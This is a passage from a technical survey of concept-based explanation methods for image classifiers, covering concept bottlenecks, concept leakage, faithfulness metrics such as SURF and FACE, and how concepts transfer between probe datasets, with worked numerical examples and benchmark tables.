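Suppose an image has the distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) over "large body", "brown" and "black". The average distributions are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for grizzly bears and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for buffalo. The image's divergence is about 0.012 from the grizzly bear average and 0.096 from the buffalo average, so the classifier labels it "grizzly bear". Only the colours contribute to these divergences, because "large body" has the same value in all three distributions.

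Wang and colleagues support their explanations mainly with pictures. For each prototype they show the five images with the strongest response, which range from patches of one colour in early layers to animal parts in late ones. This helps readers name a prototype but does not test whether the name is right.

Wang, Wang and Chiu (2026), in *MCPNet++*, extended the method to transformers and used a language model to propose descriptions of each concept. During training, they randomly dropped the concepts of one layer at a time so that the classifier could not rely on a single level. They also tested explanations by editing images. In one example, the classifier labelled a wolf as a fox, but labelled it correctly after they turned its fur grey. This edit directly tests a suspected cause, but a single chosen example can't show how often the explanations pass such a test.

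### Contributions that add up exactly

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, wanted every logit to be an exact sum of concept contributions, and every concept activation an exact sum of pixel contributions. They used B-cos networks, in which each neuron computes

$$a = \big|\cos(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})\big|^{B-1}\; \hat{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a weight vector of length 1 and there is no bias. Take $B = 2$, the input (3, 4) and the weights (1, 0). The product $\hat{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. For this input, the neuron acts like a linear one with the weights (0.6, 0). A stack of such layers is also linear for any one image, so its effective weights follow by multiplication.

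FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes only the rebuilt activations onwards. This discards the residual, so the whole logit comes from the concepts:

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_k \text{contribution}_{k,c}, \qquad \text{activation}_k = \sum_p \text{contribution}_{p,k}$$

Here $k$ runs over the concepts and $p$ over the pixel values. For one picture of a school bus, an early concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the logit. All classes share one dictionary, so the method can also show why the network confuses two classes. When it mistook basketball for volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits. ACE finds concepts separately for each class, so it could not have shown this overlap.

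Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The logit and overall accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by gradients or Sobol indices. In an early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a handful of concepts contributed to every decision. FaCT's ranking still did better when the researchers protected these concepts from deletion. Such concepts may store an average activation, since the autoencoder has no bias term to do so, and they carry little information about a particular image.

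To test consistency, FaCT uses DINOv2 features to describe the pixels that each concept highlights, then measures how similar these descriptions are across images and subtracts the score of random highlighting. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, against 0.09 for single channels of a B-cos network. Volunteers in a 38-person study also rated FaCT's concepts as easier to interpret than the channels.

Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still miss an input's effect. In the example above, the second input contributes 0 because its weight is 0. Yet lowering that input from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3, so the input was suppressing the neuron. The contributions miss this because they are calculated with the cosine held fixed, although it depends on the input too. FaCT's contributions therefore add up exactly to the score, but we cannot use them to predict what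 happens when a concept changes.

### Class evidence from named regions

MCPNet and FaCT can both show where in an image a concept occurs, but their concepts have no names until a person or another model supplies them. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, build the class score from regions. CLIP first picks likely concepts from a list, a detector called Grounding DINO draws boxes around them, and Segment Anything outlines what is in the boxes. The classifier then computes concept values $z_{i,k}$ for each region $i$ and adds up the evidence:

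$$\text{logit}_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y} \Big( \sum_k w_{y,k}\, z_{i,k} + b_y \Big)$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{i,y}$ add up to 1 over the regions and determine how much each region counts toward class $y$. Suppose the region containing a bird has attention 0.8 and a value of 2 for "webbed feet", and the background has attention 0.2 and a value of 3 for "water". For the class "waterbird", "webbed feet" has weight 4 and "water" has weight 2. Ignoring the bias, the feet contribute 0.8 × 4 × 2 = 6.4 and the water contributes 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2, so the explanation shows how much each concept contributes and in which region.

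A version of the deletion test on 3,000 bird photographs removed whole regions from the calculation. Keeping only the top region preserved the prediction for 90.5% of the images, compared with 84.9% when CLIP chose the region and 68.2% for a random one. But ranking the regions by attention alone gave the same result, so this test provides no evidence about the concept names.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the concept names by comparing them with human descriptions of the birds. On a measure of ranking quality, the concept contributions scored 18.4, compared with 17.1 for names assigned by attention alone and 11.2 for random attributes. Among the first five attributes, however, the attention-based names were right more often (29.9% against 26.3%). Overall, there is much stronger evidence that the method finds the right region of the image than that it gives the right reason for the classification.

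Separating regions might also keep a classifier from using the background. Waterbirds is a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto scenes of water or land, and in most training images the background matches the kind of bird. An ordinary network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the hardest combination of bird and background. The region-based model had a lower average, 85.7%, but reached 72.0% on the hardest combination. DFR, a method that retrains the last layer to resist such shortcuts, did better on both, with 94.2% and 92.9%, but it gives no explanation.

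### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

These are percentages of correct answers for the same backbone, the part of the network that computes the features, with an ordinary final classifier and with concepts:

| Design | Backbone | Dataset | Ordinary | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPNet | ResNet50 | AWA2, 50 kinds of animal | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| MCPNet | ResNet50 | Caltech101, varied objects | 94.2 | 93.9 |
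| MCPNet | ResNet50 | CUB, 200 bird species | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Named regions | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| Named regions | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Places365, scenes | 55.1 | 51.2 |
| Named regions | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CUB | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| Named regions | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100, small pictures | 86.4 | 85.3 |

MCPNet lost at most 1.6 points of accuracy across five backbones and three datasets. FaCT lost less than 3% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. Its baselines were B-cos networks rather than ordinary ones, so this figure excludes any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers.

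Building concepts into a classifier thus reduces its accuracy only slightly, but this does not show whether the classifier uses the concepts in the way their names suggest.

### Hidden information in concept values

Suppose a bottleneck has one concept, "black plumage", and is used to distinguish ravens from crows. Both birds are black, so the concept's true value doesn't help, and guessing is right half the time. But if the network happens to output 0.9 for ravens and 0.8 for crows, the final layer can put its threshold at 0.85 and get every image right, though the displayed reason, "black plumage", would not explain how it separated the two birds.

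Researchers call this concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, by

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

which means that the predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ carries more information about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by the accuracy a model gains over the best possible classifier that sees only the true concepts. In the raven example the gain is 50 percentage points.

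Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable. If someone saw a value of 0.8 for a plainly black crow and raised it to 1, the classifier would change its answer to "raven". One remedy is to use a hard bottleneck, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which rounds each concept value to 0 or 1 before the final layer. In the example, this would remove the leak but also the accuracy that depended on it.

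*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the labels. Label-free bottlenecks, which get their concept labels from CLIP instead of people, leaked strongly in these tests.

A low leakage score also doesn't show that a classifier uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four bottleneck designs by how much more information about the class their predicted concepts carry than the true concepts do. An energy-based design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for the standard bottleneck. It scored low because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so hiding extra information in the concepts would not improve its predictions.

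The region-based classifier has a similar bypass, because it computes attention from all of a region's features and not just from its concept values. Eisenberg and colleagues found that the model did not need this bypass to maintain its accuracy. With attention computed from the concept values, accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds group was 72.2%, compared with 71.3% for the full model in the same test. They also removed the loss that ties concept values to their names, and accuracy was 72.0%, so it did not depend on the names either.

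### Bottlenecks added after training

A post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps the backbone $f$ of a finished network fixed and adds two parts:

$$y = h\big(\pi(f(\mathbf{x}))\big)$$

The projection $\pi$ turns activations into concept values, and a new classifier $h$ replaces the original final layer. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, June 2026) showed that the accuracy of $h$ is weak evidence about the concepts. On CIFAR-100 with a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone, bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

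A classifier can reproduce the original network's logit even when its concepts are arbitrary directions. Suppose the original network computes a logit as $2a_1 + a_2$, and an image has the activations (3, 4), so the logit is 10. Two arbitrary directions, (1, 2) and (1, −1), give the "concept values" $c_1 = 11$ and $c_2 = -1$. For every image, $c_1 + c_2 = 2a_1 + a_2$, so the new classifier can reproduce the original logit by adding the two values. If someone had named these directions "webbed feet" and "yellow belly", the explanation would look normal. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case for a linear final layer. If the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random concepts are enough to recover them.

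The researchers then tested $\pi$ itself on Elements, a synthetic dataset of shapes with known colours and textures. They compared the trained classifier $h$ with one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. If the concept values represent the concepts they are named after, the correct rule should work too.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained $h$ | Class accuracy, correct rule |
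|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, images in another style | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so none of the failures showed up in its accuracy. In the second row, the example images came from a different source than the task images, as they often do when people use CAVs. The concept detector was right 98% of the time on its own examples but only 77% on the task. To predict this problem, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell the example images from the task images. The easier they are to tell apart, the worse the concepts transfer, with a correlation above 0.9. The check needs no concept labels for the task.

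Random labelling errors did almost no harm because they cancel out during training. Systematic errors, such as labelling "boat" whenever an image contains water, do not cancel out. Grounding DINO, which was trained on photographs, often missed shapes and textures that were present. Its concept accuracy of 0.85 probably reflects the many concepts it correctly marked as absent.

The study also proposes ranking sources of labels by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best of the three models tested, with a correlation of 0.142, although its concepts were almost useless for the correct rule. The correlation is therefore a poor guide unless we also look at the errors themselves. Abstract shapes are hard for models that learned from photographs, so the failures may be milder on ordinary images.

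### Bottlenecks from discovered concepts

If named concepts fit a network badly, researchers can instead start from the concepts it already has. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck this way, called M-CBM, in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. A sparse autoencoder first extracts concepts from the finished network. The language model GPT-4.1 then proposes a name for each concept, based on ten images that activate it and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 also labels the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new concept layer is trained on these labels.

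FaCT uses its autoencoder's values directly. The researchers instead trained the concept layer on the labels, because a name is only a hypothesis about what an autoencoder entry responds to. This training ties the layer's values to the names, but it also takes the model another step away from the original network. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

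To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues compare models that use equally few concepts. They count how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the total size of the contributions. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three cover 96%, so the count is 3. With an average count of 5, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Backbone | Original network | M-CBM | Label-free bottleneck |
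|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNet18 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 58.1 |
| ISIC2018, skin lesions | ResNet50 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 61.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random words. On CUB, real concepts did better than random words when 3 to 5 were used, but with about 10 or more the difference nearly vanished. So the names matter only when the explanation is short. Even then, random words did far better than chance, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of concepts does not eliminate leakage.

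The explanations can still help find errors. In one skin image, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted "basal cell carcinoma". Setting this concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct class.

De Santis and colleagues ask whether M-CBM can serve as an interpretable approximation of the original network. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that it can, because the new final layer learns from the correct labels rather than from the original network's predictions. With accuracies of 76.7% and 73.7% on CUB, the two models could predict different classes for as few as 3% of the images or as many as about half.

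## How faithfully do concept explanations reproduce what a network computes?

Similar accuracy is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful, so researchers have to compare the explanation with the network's own outputs. They do this in two ways. A deletion test removes the explanation's highest-ranked concepts and measures how much the network's performance falls. A surrogate test leaves the image unchanged, uses the explanation to predict the network's output, and measures the error.

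### Problems with deletion tests

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025; CVPR 2026) points out that each new method for discovering concepts came with its own test, so the published scores are hard to compare. To remove a concept, ACE's test covered its regions with grey, MCD's painted over them to match the surroundings, and HU-MCD's masked them inside the network. CRAFT's test set the concept's amount to zero and rebuilt the activations without it.

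It is unclear how to remove a concept without disturbing others. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with "stripes" as the direction (1, 0) and "fur" as the direction (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with fur and no stripes has the activations (3, 4). Removing the stripes component leaves (0, 4), which weakens the fur signal even though the photograph has no stripes.

The altered input may also be unlike anything the network has seen. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on such pictures, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the necessary information was still there, so the first network failed mainly because the pictures were unlike those it had been trained on.

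The ROAR procedure retrains the network after each removal of features. It was tested on an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though only useless features were gone, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 had been removed.

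But a retrained network can use different features from the original. If two parts of a bird are equally informative and the original network used only one, the retrained network can switch to the other when that part is removed, and the test will show no loss. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this finding to a later test called ROAD, which fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining.

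In a network's last layer, only a linear step separates the activations from the logits, so setting a concept's amount to zero changes the logit by exactly that amount times the concept's weight, however unusual the resulting activation is. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove that in this case adding a concept, removing it, and multiplying its amount by the gradient all give the same contribution. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and don't use them, which is too strict for last-layer concepts. The objection that deletion creates strange inputs does apply fully to deleted pixels and to earlier layers.

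Deletion tests remain common. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, inserts and deletes concepts to measure how completely they account for the output. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar test and notes that removing concepts can change a logit by more than its full value. For example, if two concepts contribute 10 and −4 to a logit of 6, removing the first lowers the logit by 10, so scores of this kind are not shares of the output.

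### The ICE and ConceptSHAP measures

The designers of ICE used a surrogate test, which compares the output from the rebuilt activations with the original. One of their measures is the relative error in the logit of the correct class $t$,

$$\frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|}$$

where $y_t$ is the network's logit and $\hat{y}_t$ the one from the rebuilt activations. The other is the share of images for which both outputs have the same top class.

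ConceptSHAP, a 2020 method that looks for concepts sufficient to preserve accuracy, uses a more elaborate test. It trains a small two-layer network to turn concept values back into activations. The score is the classifier's accuracy with these activations divided by its original accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. For example, if accuracy is 80% with the reconstructed activations, 95% originally and 1% for random guessing, the score is 79/94, or 0.84.

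Kumar and Ahuja object to both measures for three reasons. First, a reader who sees a few concepts with importance scores can't rebuild thousands of activations from them, so a complicated surrogate may predict the output well even when no reader could. Second, neither measure uses the importance scores, so wrong scores go unnoticed. Third, both cover only the correct class or the top class, so they miss errors in all the others.

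### How SURF works

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts each logit by multiplying the amount of each concept by its importance and adding the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, u_{i,k}$$

Here $u_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ in the image, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, and $K$ is the number of concepts. Apart from the bias, a network's last layer has the same form. Suppose the weight vector for a class is (3, 4). It has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), so we can treat (0.6, 0.8) as a concept with importance 5. An image with activations (2, 1) contains 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units of this concept. Multiplying by the importance gives 5 × 2 = 10, which is the logit without the bias.

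SURF has two error measures. With $N$ images and $C$ classes, the first is the average error in the logits,

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{NC} \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

and the second compares the probabilities $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ that softmax computes from the two sets of logits:

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{i=1}^{C} |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

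The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much probability the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. If a network with two classes computes the logits 4 and 2, and the surrogate predicts 3 and 2, the logit error is 0.5. The network's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the surrogate's are 0.73 and 0.27, so the probability error is 0.15.

Each measure detects errors that the other misses. If the surrogate predicted logits of 9 and 7, the probability error would be zero but the logit error would be 5. With 101 classes, an error of 5 in the top class's logit alone would add only 0.05 to the logit error, but it could change the probabilities completely.

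### A check with randomised explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three artificial ones. The first was perfect because it used the last layer's weights as directions and importances. The second kept the directions but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1. The third also used random directions. A sound measure should give the first explanation a perfect score, the second a worse score and the third the worst. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of object images in 101 classes.

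| Measure | Result | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ICE | Probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | Same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | Same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF | Probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. ConceptSHAP's measure rated the meaningless explanation best, presumably because its surrogate has about a million trained parameters and can learn the classification on its own.

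ICE's measure didn't change when the importances were random because it never uses them. In the example with the weights (3, 4), it would rebuild the activations as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the last layer would turn these into the correct logit of 10 whatever importance the explanation displayed. The measure therefore can't detect errors in importances that a method computes separately. But Kůr and colleagues show that ICE's own last-layer contributions and the bias add up to exactly the logit from the rebuilt activations, so the measure does test explanations that use these contributions.

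The SURF results also show why agreement on the top class is a weak test. With random importances, the surrogate still predicted the right class for 97.5% of the images, although its probabilities were almost entirely wrong. The random importances were probably much smaller than the true ones, which would shrink all the logits and make the classes look about equally likely.

### The scores of seven methods

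Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods with five concepts per output. One of them, CDISCO, finds directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and ranks them by gradients. The last row of the table repeats the random explanation from the check, which used the same network.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
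| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

The researchers conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Four of the seven had a larger logit error than the random explanation. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and its ranking of the classes had a correlation of only 0.366 with the network's. Yet five of the methods nearly always identified the network's top class, so an explanation can get that class right and still reveal little about how close the others came.

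The scores varied between networks. In Kumar and Ahuja's tests on the same images, the sparse autoencoder's probability error was 0.226 for InceptionV3 but 0.567 for VGG11. ICE's top class matched VGG11's for 93.7% of images but InceptionV3's for only 50.3%.

In a second task, MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, predicted whether celebrity portraits from CelebA showed attributes such as blond hair. MCD did best, with a logit error of 2.83 and an accuracy of 96.6%. The sparse autoencoder followed with 3.16 and 81.9%, then ICE with 5.55 and 76.1%. CDISCO and ConceptSHAP were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and CRAFT was right only 19.6% of the time.

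In a third task, a vision transformer estimated people's ages from photographs. The sparse autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's own estimates differed from people's true ages by 5.14 years. ICE and CRAFT couldn't be used because the transformer has negative activations.

On Caltech-101, adding concepts consistently made explanations more faithful only for MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains soon levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods barely improved or got worse on at least one measure. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts. HU-MCD's designers had reported a general advantage, but they measured it with a deletion test.

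### Where the errors come from

A poor SURF score can mean that the concepts are bad, or that the importance scores were not designed to be weights in a sum. In an earlier example, a photograph contained one unit each of two concepts, which contributed 2 and 1 to a logit of 3. Their Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses as importances, were 0.8 and 0.2. SURF would add these indices and predict a logit of 1, even though the two concepts fully account for the actual logit of 3.

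Sobol indices and CRAFT's concept amounts are also never negative, so CRAFT's surrogate can predict a negative logit only if its bias is negative. This may explain its 19.6% on CelebA, where most attributes are absent from most portraits and the correct logit is usually negative. Kumar and Ahuja scored ICE's concepts with TCAV. If they used the standard TCAV scores, which are shares of images and so can't be negative, ICE had the same kind of problem. MCD and HU-MCD had an advantage because their importances came directly from the classifier's weights, which can be negative.

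The poor scores still show that a reader can't work out the logit from CRAFT's concepts and importances, and would be wrong to treat the importances as contributions to it.

SURF also tests every class's concepts on every image. ICE, CRAFT, MCD and HU-MCD learn the concepts of "rabbit" only from images that the network labels "rabbit", but SURF then uses those concepts to predict the rabbit logit for a picture of a piano. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a main reason for the large errors. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that a surrogate fitted around a single example may score differently on a different set of test cases. Testing on other classes' images matters to someone who asks why the network chose "rabbit" over "hare", because the explanation must get both logits right for the same picture. It may matter less to a reader who only wants to know what makes the network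 recognise rabbits.

"Five concepts" also means different things for different methods. An MCD concept can contain dozens of directions, and SURF gives each direction its own weight. The sparse autoencoder had one set of 505 concepts for all classes, with at most five active at once. It learned them from images of every class, and this broader training may explain part of its lead.

Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF works only for the final layer, because the non-linear steps that follow earlier layers would break the simple sum. They also stress that it doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts. For example, the last layer's own weights would get a perfect score, although a direction across 2,048 neurons means nothing to a reader.

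Kůr and colleagues separate the possible sources of error more carefully. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the resulting difference in the output. The completeness error is what would remain if we combined the concept values in the best possible way, and the attribution error is the difference between the network's output and the sum of the displayed contributions. They prove that

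$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activations. For a single logit in the last layer, it is the length of the class's weight vector. With the weights (3, 1, −0.5), $L$ is about 3.2. A reconstruction error of length 1 changes the logit by 3.2 if it points along the weights, and by nothing if it is at right angles to them.

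They tested these bounds on a ResNet-50 with PCA, NMF, k-means and two kinds of autoencoder, using 5, 25 or 50 concepts. In the last layer, the fidelity error was only about a quarter of the bound, so most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Training a new function to predict the outputs from the concept values reduced the error by at most about 9%. For the four methods with linear decoders, the concepts' contributions added up almost perfectly to the reconstructed output. So in the last layer, a method that displays proper contributions is unfaithful only because its concepts reconstruct imperfectly.

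### FACE

NMF tries to rebuild the activations as closely as possible and ignores how the classifier uses them. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the classifier's predictions to the objective. In the notation used earlier for factorisation, their method minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert A - UV \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p} \,\|\, \mathbf{q}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p} \,\|\, \mathbf{q}) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

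where $\mathbf{p}$ contains the class probabilities from the original activations $A$, $\mathbf{q}$ contains those from the rebuilt activations $UV$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical. It also limits how far apart they can be, because the sum of the differences $|p_i - q_i|$ is never more than $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

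The inequality from Kůr and colleagues shows that a small reconstruction error gives some guarantee about the predictions, though a weak one when the classifier's weights are large. Bhusal and colleagues argue that a small error alone guarantees nothing, which the inequality contradicts, but they did find a practical problem. Among train images that the network had classified correctly, only 40% were still classified correctly from the activations CRAFT rebuilt, while FACE kept every prediction in the classes they tested.

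The main comparison used 25 concepts per class, with ten classes from ImageNet, five from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and four attributes from CelebA. To measure deletion, the researchers set the concepts to zero in order of importance and averaged the fall in accuracy. To measure insertion, they started with no concepts and averaged the accuracy as they added them. Higher is better for both. These are the results for ResNet-34:

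| Dataset | Method | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.883 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.458 | 0.894 | 0.971 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.365 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.604 | 0.953 |
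| CelebA | FACE | 0.021 | 0.635 | 0.971 |

FACE also came first on all three measures with MobileNetV2. As expected, it didn't rebuild the activations as closely as ICE did.

It is less clear that the new term is responsible for this result. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet images, Bhusal and colleagues varied the term's weight, $\lambda$, from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{20}$. The divergence was 0.302 at every value up to $10^{-5}$ and higher at every larger value. They chose $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO in a later test. A term multiplied by $10^{-25}$ has no practical effect, so the term apparently did not reduce the divergence at $10^{-5}$ either, although it is meant to.

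FACE's starting point may matter more. CRAFT and ICE leave the factorisation to standard software, whereas FACE starts from a singular value decomposition and improves it step by step. For the class "golf", replacing random starting values with this decomposition raised FACE's deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92 and lowered the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. Running FACE from the same starting point with $\lambda = 0$ would show how much the new term adds. There is some evidence that the term helps, since replacing the KL divergence with the squared error of the logits lowered the ImageNet deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824. The term is also more likely to have helped on CelebA, where a large $\lambda$ worked best.

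The high deletion scores could also arise because the explanations rest largely on one concept per class. With 25 concepts, the best possible score is 25/26, or 0.96, which a method reaches when removing the first concept makes every prediction wrong. FACE came close to this on ImageNet and COCO. On COCO, the Gini index of its importance scores, a measure of inequality, averaged 0.947, close to the maximum of 0.96 for 25 concepts. An average of 0.947 requires the top concept to hold at least 84% of the total importance on average. Sobol indices exaggerate such differences because they grow with the square of a contribution, but one concept per class still seems to dominate.

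Bhusal and colleagues consider this concentration an advantage of FACE because it gives the reader less to take in. However, a concept that only represented the average activation of the class would also do well on both tests, and the reader would learn almost nothing from it about what the network recognises.

Different methods can attribute the same class to different features. For portraits labelled "gray hair", the top concept showed hair with CRAFT, the forehead with ICE, and other parts of the face with FACE. The researchers infer from FACE's better scores that the network relies on facial features. Recolouring the hair in some portraits and running the classifier again would test this more directly.

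## Do concepts found in one network or dataset hold in another?

Suppose someone runs CRAFT on a ResNet-50 and finds that the network recognises barbells partly by the hands that lift them. Whether this result carries over can mean three things:

- whether CRAFT runs on a vision transformer at all
- whether a vision transformer also uses hands to recognise barbells
- whether CRAFT would find the same concept in the same ResNet-50 with different photographs.

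NMF can't handle negative activations, so Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, used it for ResNets and switched to semi-NMF for transformers. Even when a method runs on both networks, it may describe one better than the other. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that their reconstruction error varied between networks, which may explain some of the differences they found between concepts.

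### The same network with different probe images

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) kept the network fixed and changed only the probe dataset. The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365. The probe datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), which both have human labels for objects and their parts.

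The researchers fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answer from as few objects in the picture as possible. For "corn field", the main concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. For "hockey arena", they were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

They then used NetDissect, which names a neuron after the labelled regions that best match the places where it is most active. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names with the two datasets. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Such a neuron might respond to both, but the name from one dataset usually scored below NetDissect's threshold in the other.

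Finally, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with average scores of 92.0 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.09, so they were nearly at right angles. The CAVs that Astolfi and colleagues trained on photographs and on generated images agreed much better, but that study used other networks.

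Two concept activation vectors (CAVs) can both detect the same concept well but point in different directions if they rely on different cues. Suppose neuron 1 responds to fur and neuron 2 to grass. In a dataset where dogs are the only furry animals, the direction (1, 0) detects dogs well. In another dataset, where dogs stand on lawns and cats sit indoors, (0, 1) works better. If the class "park" has the weights (0, 2), its sensitivity to "dog" is 0 with the first CAV and 2 with the second.

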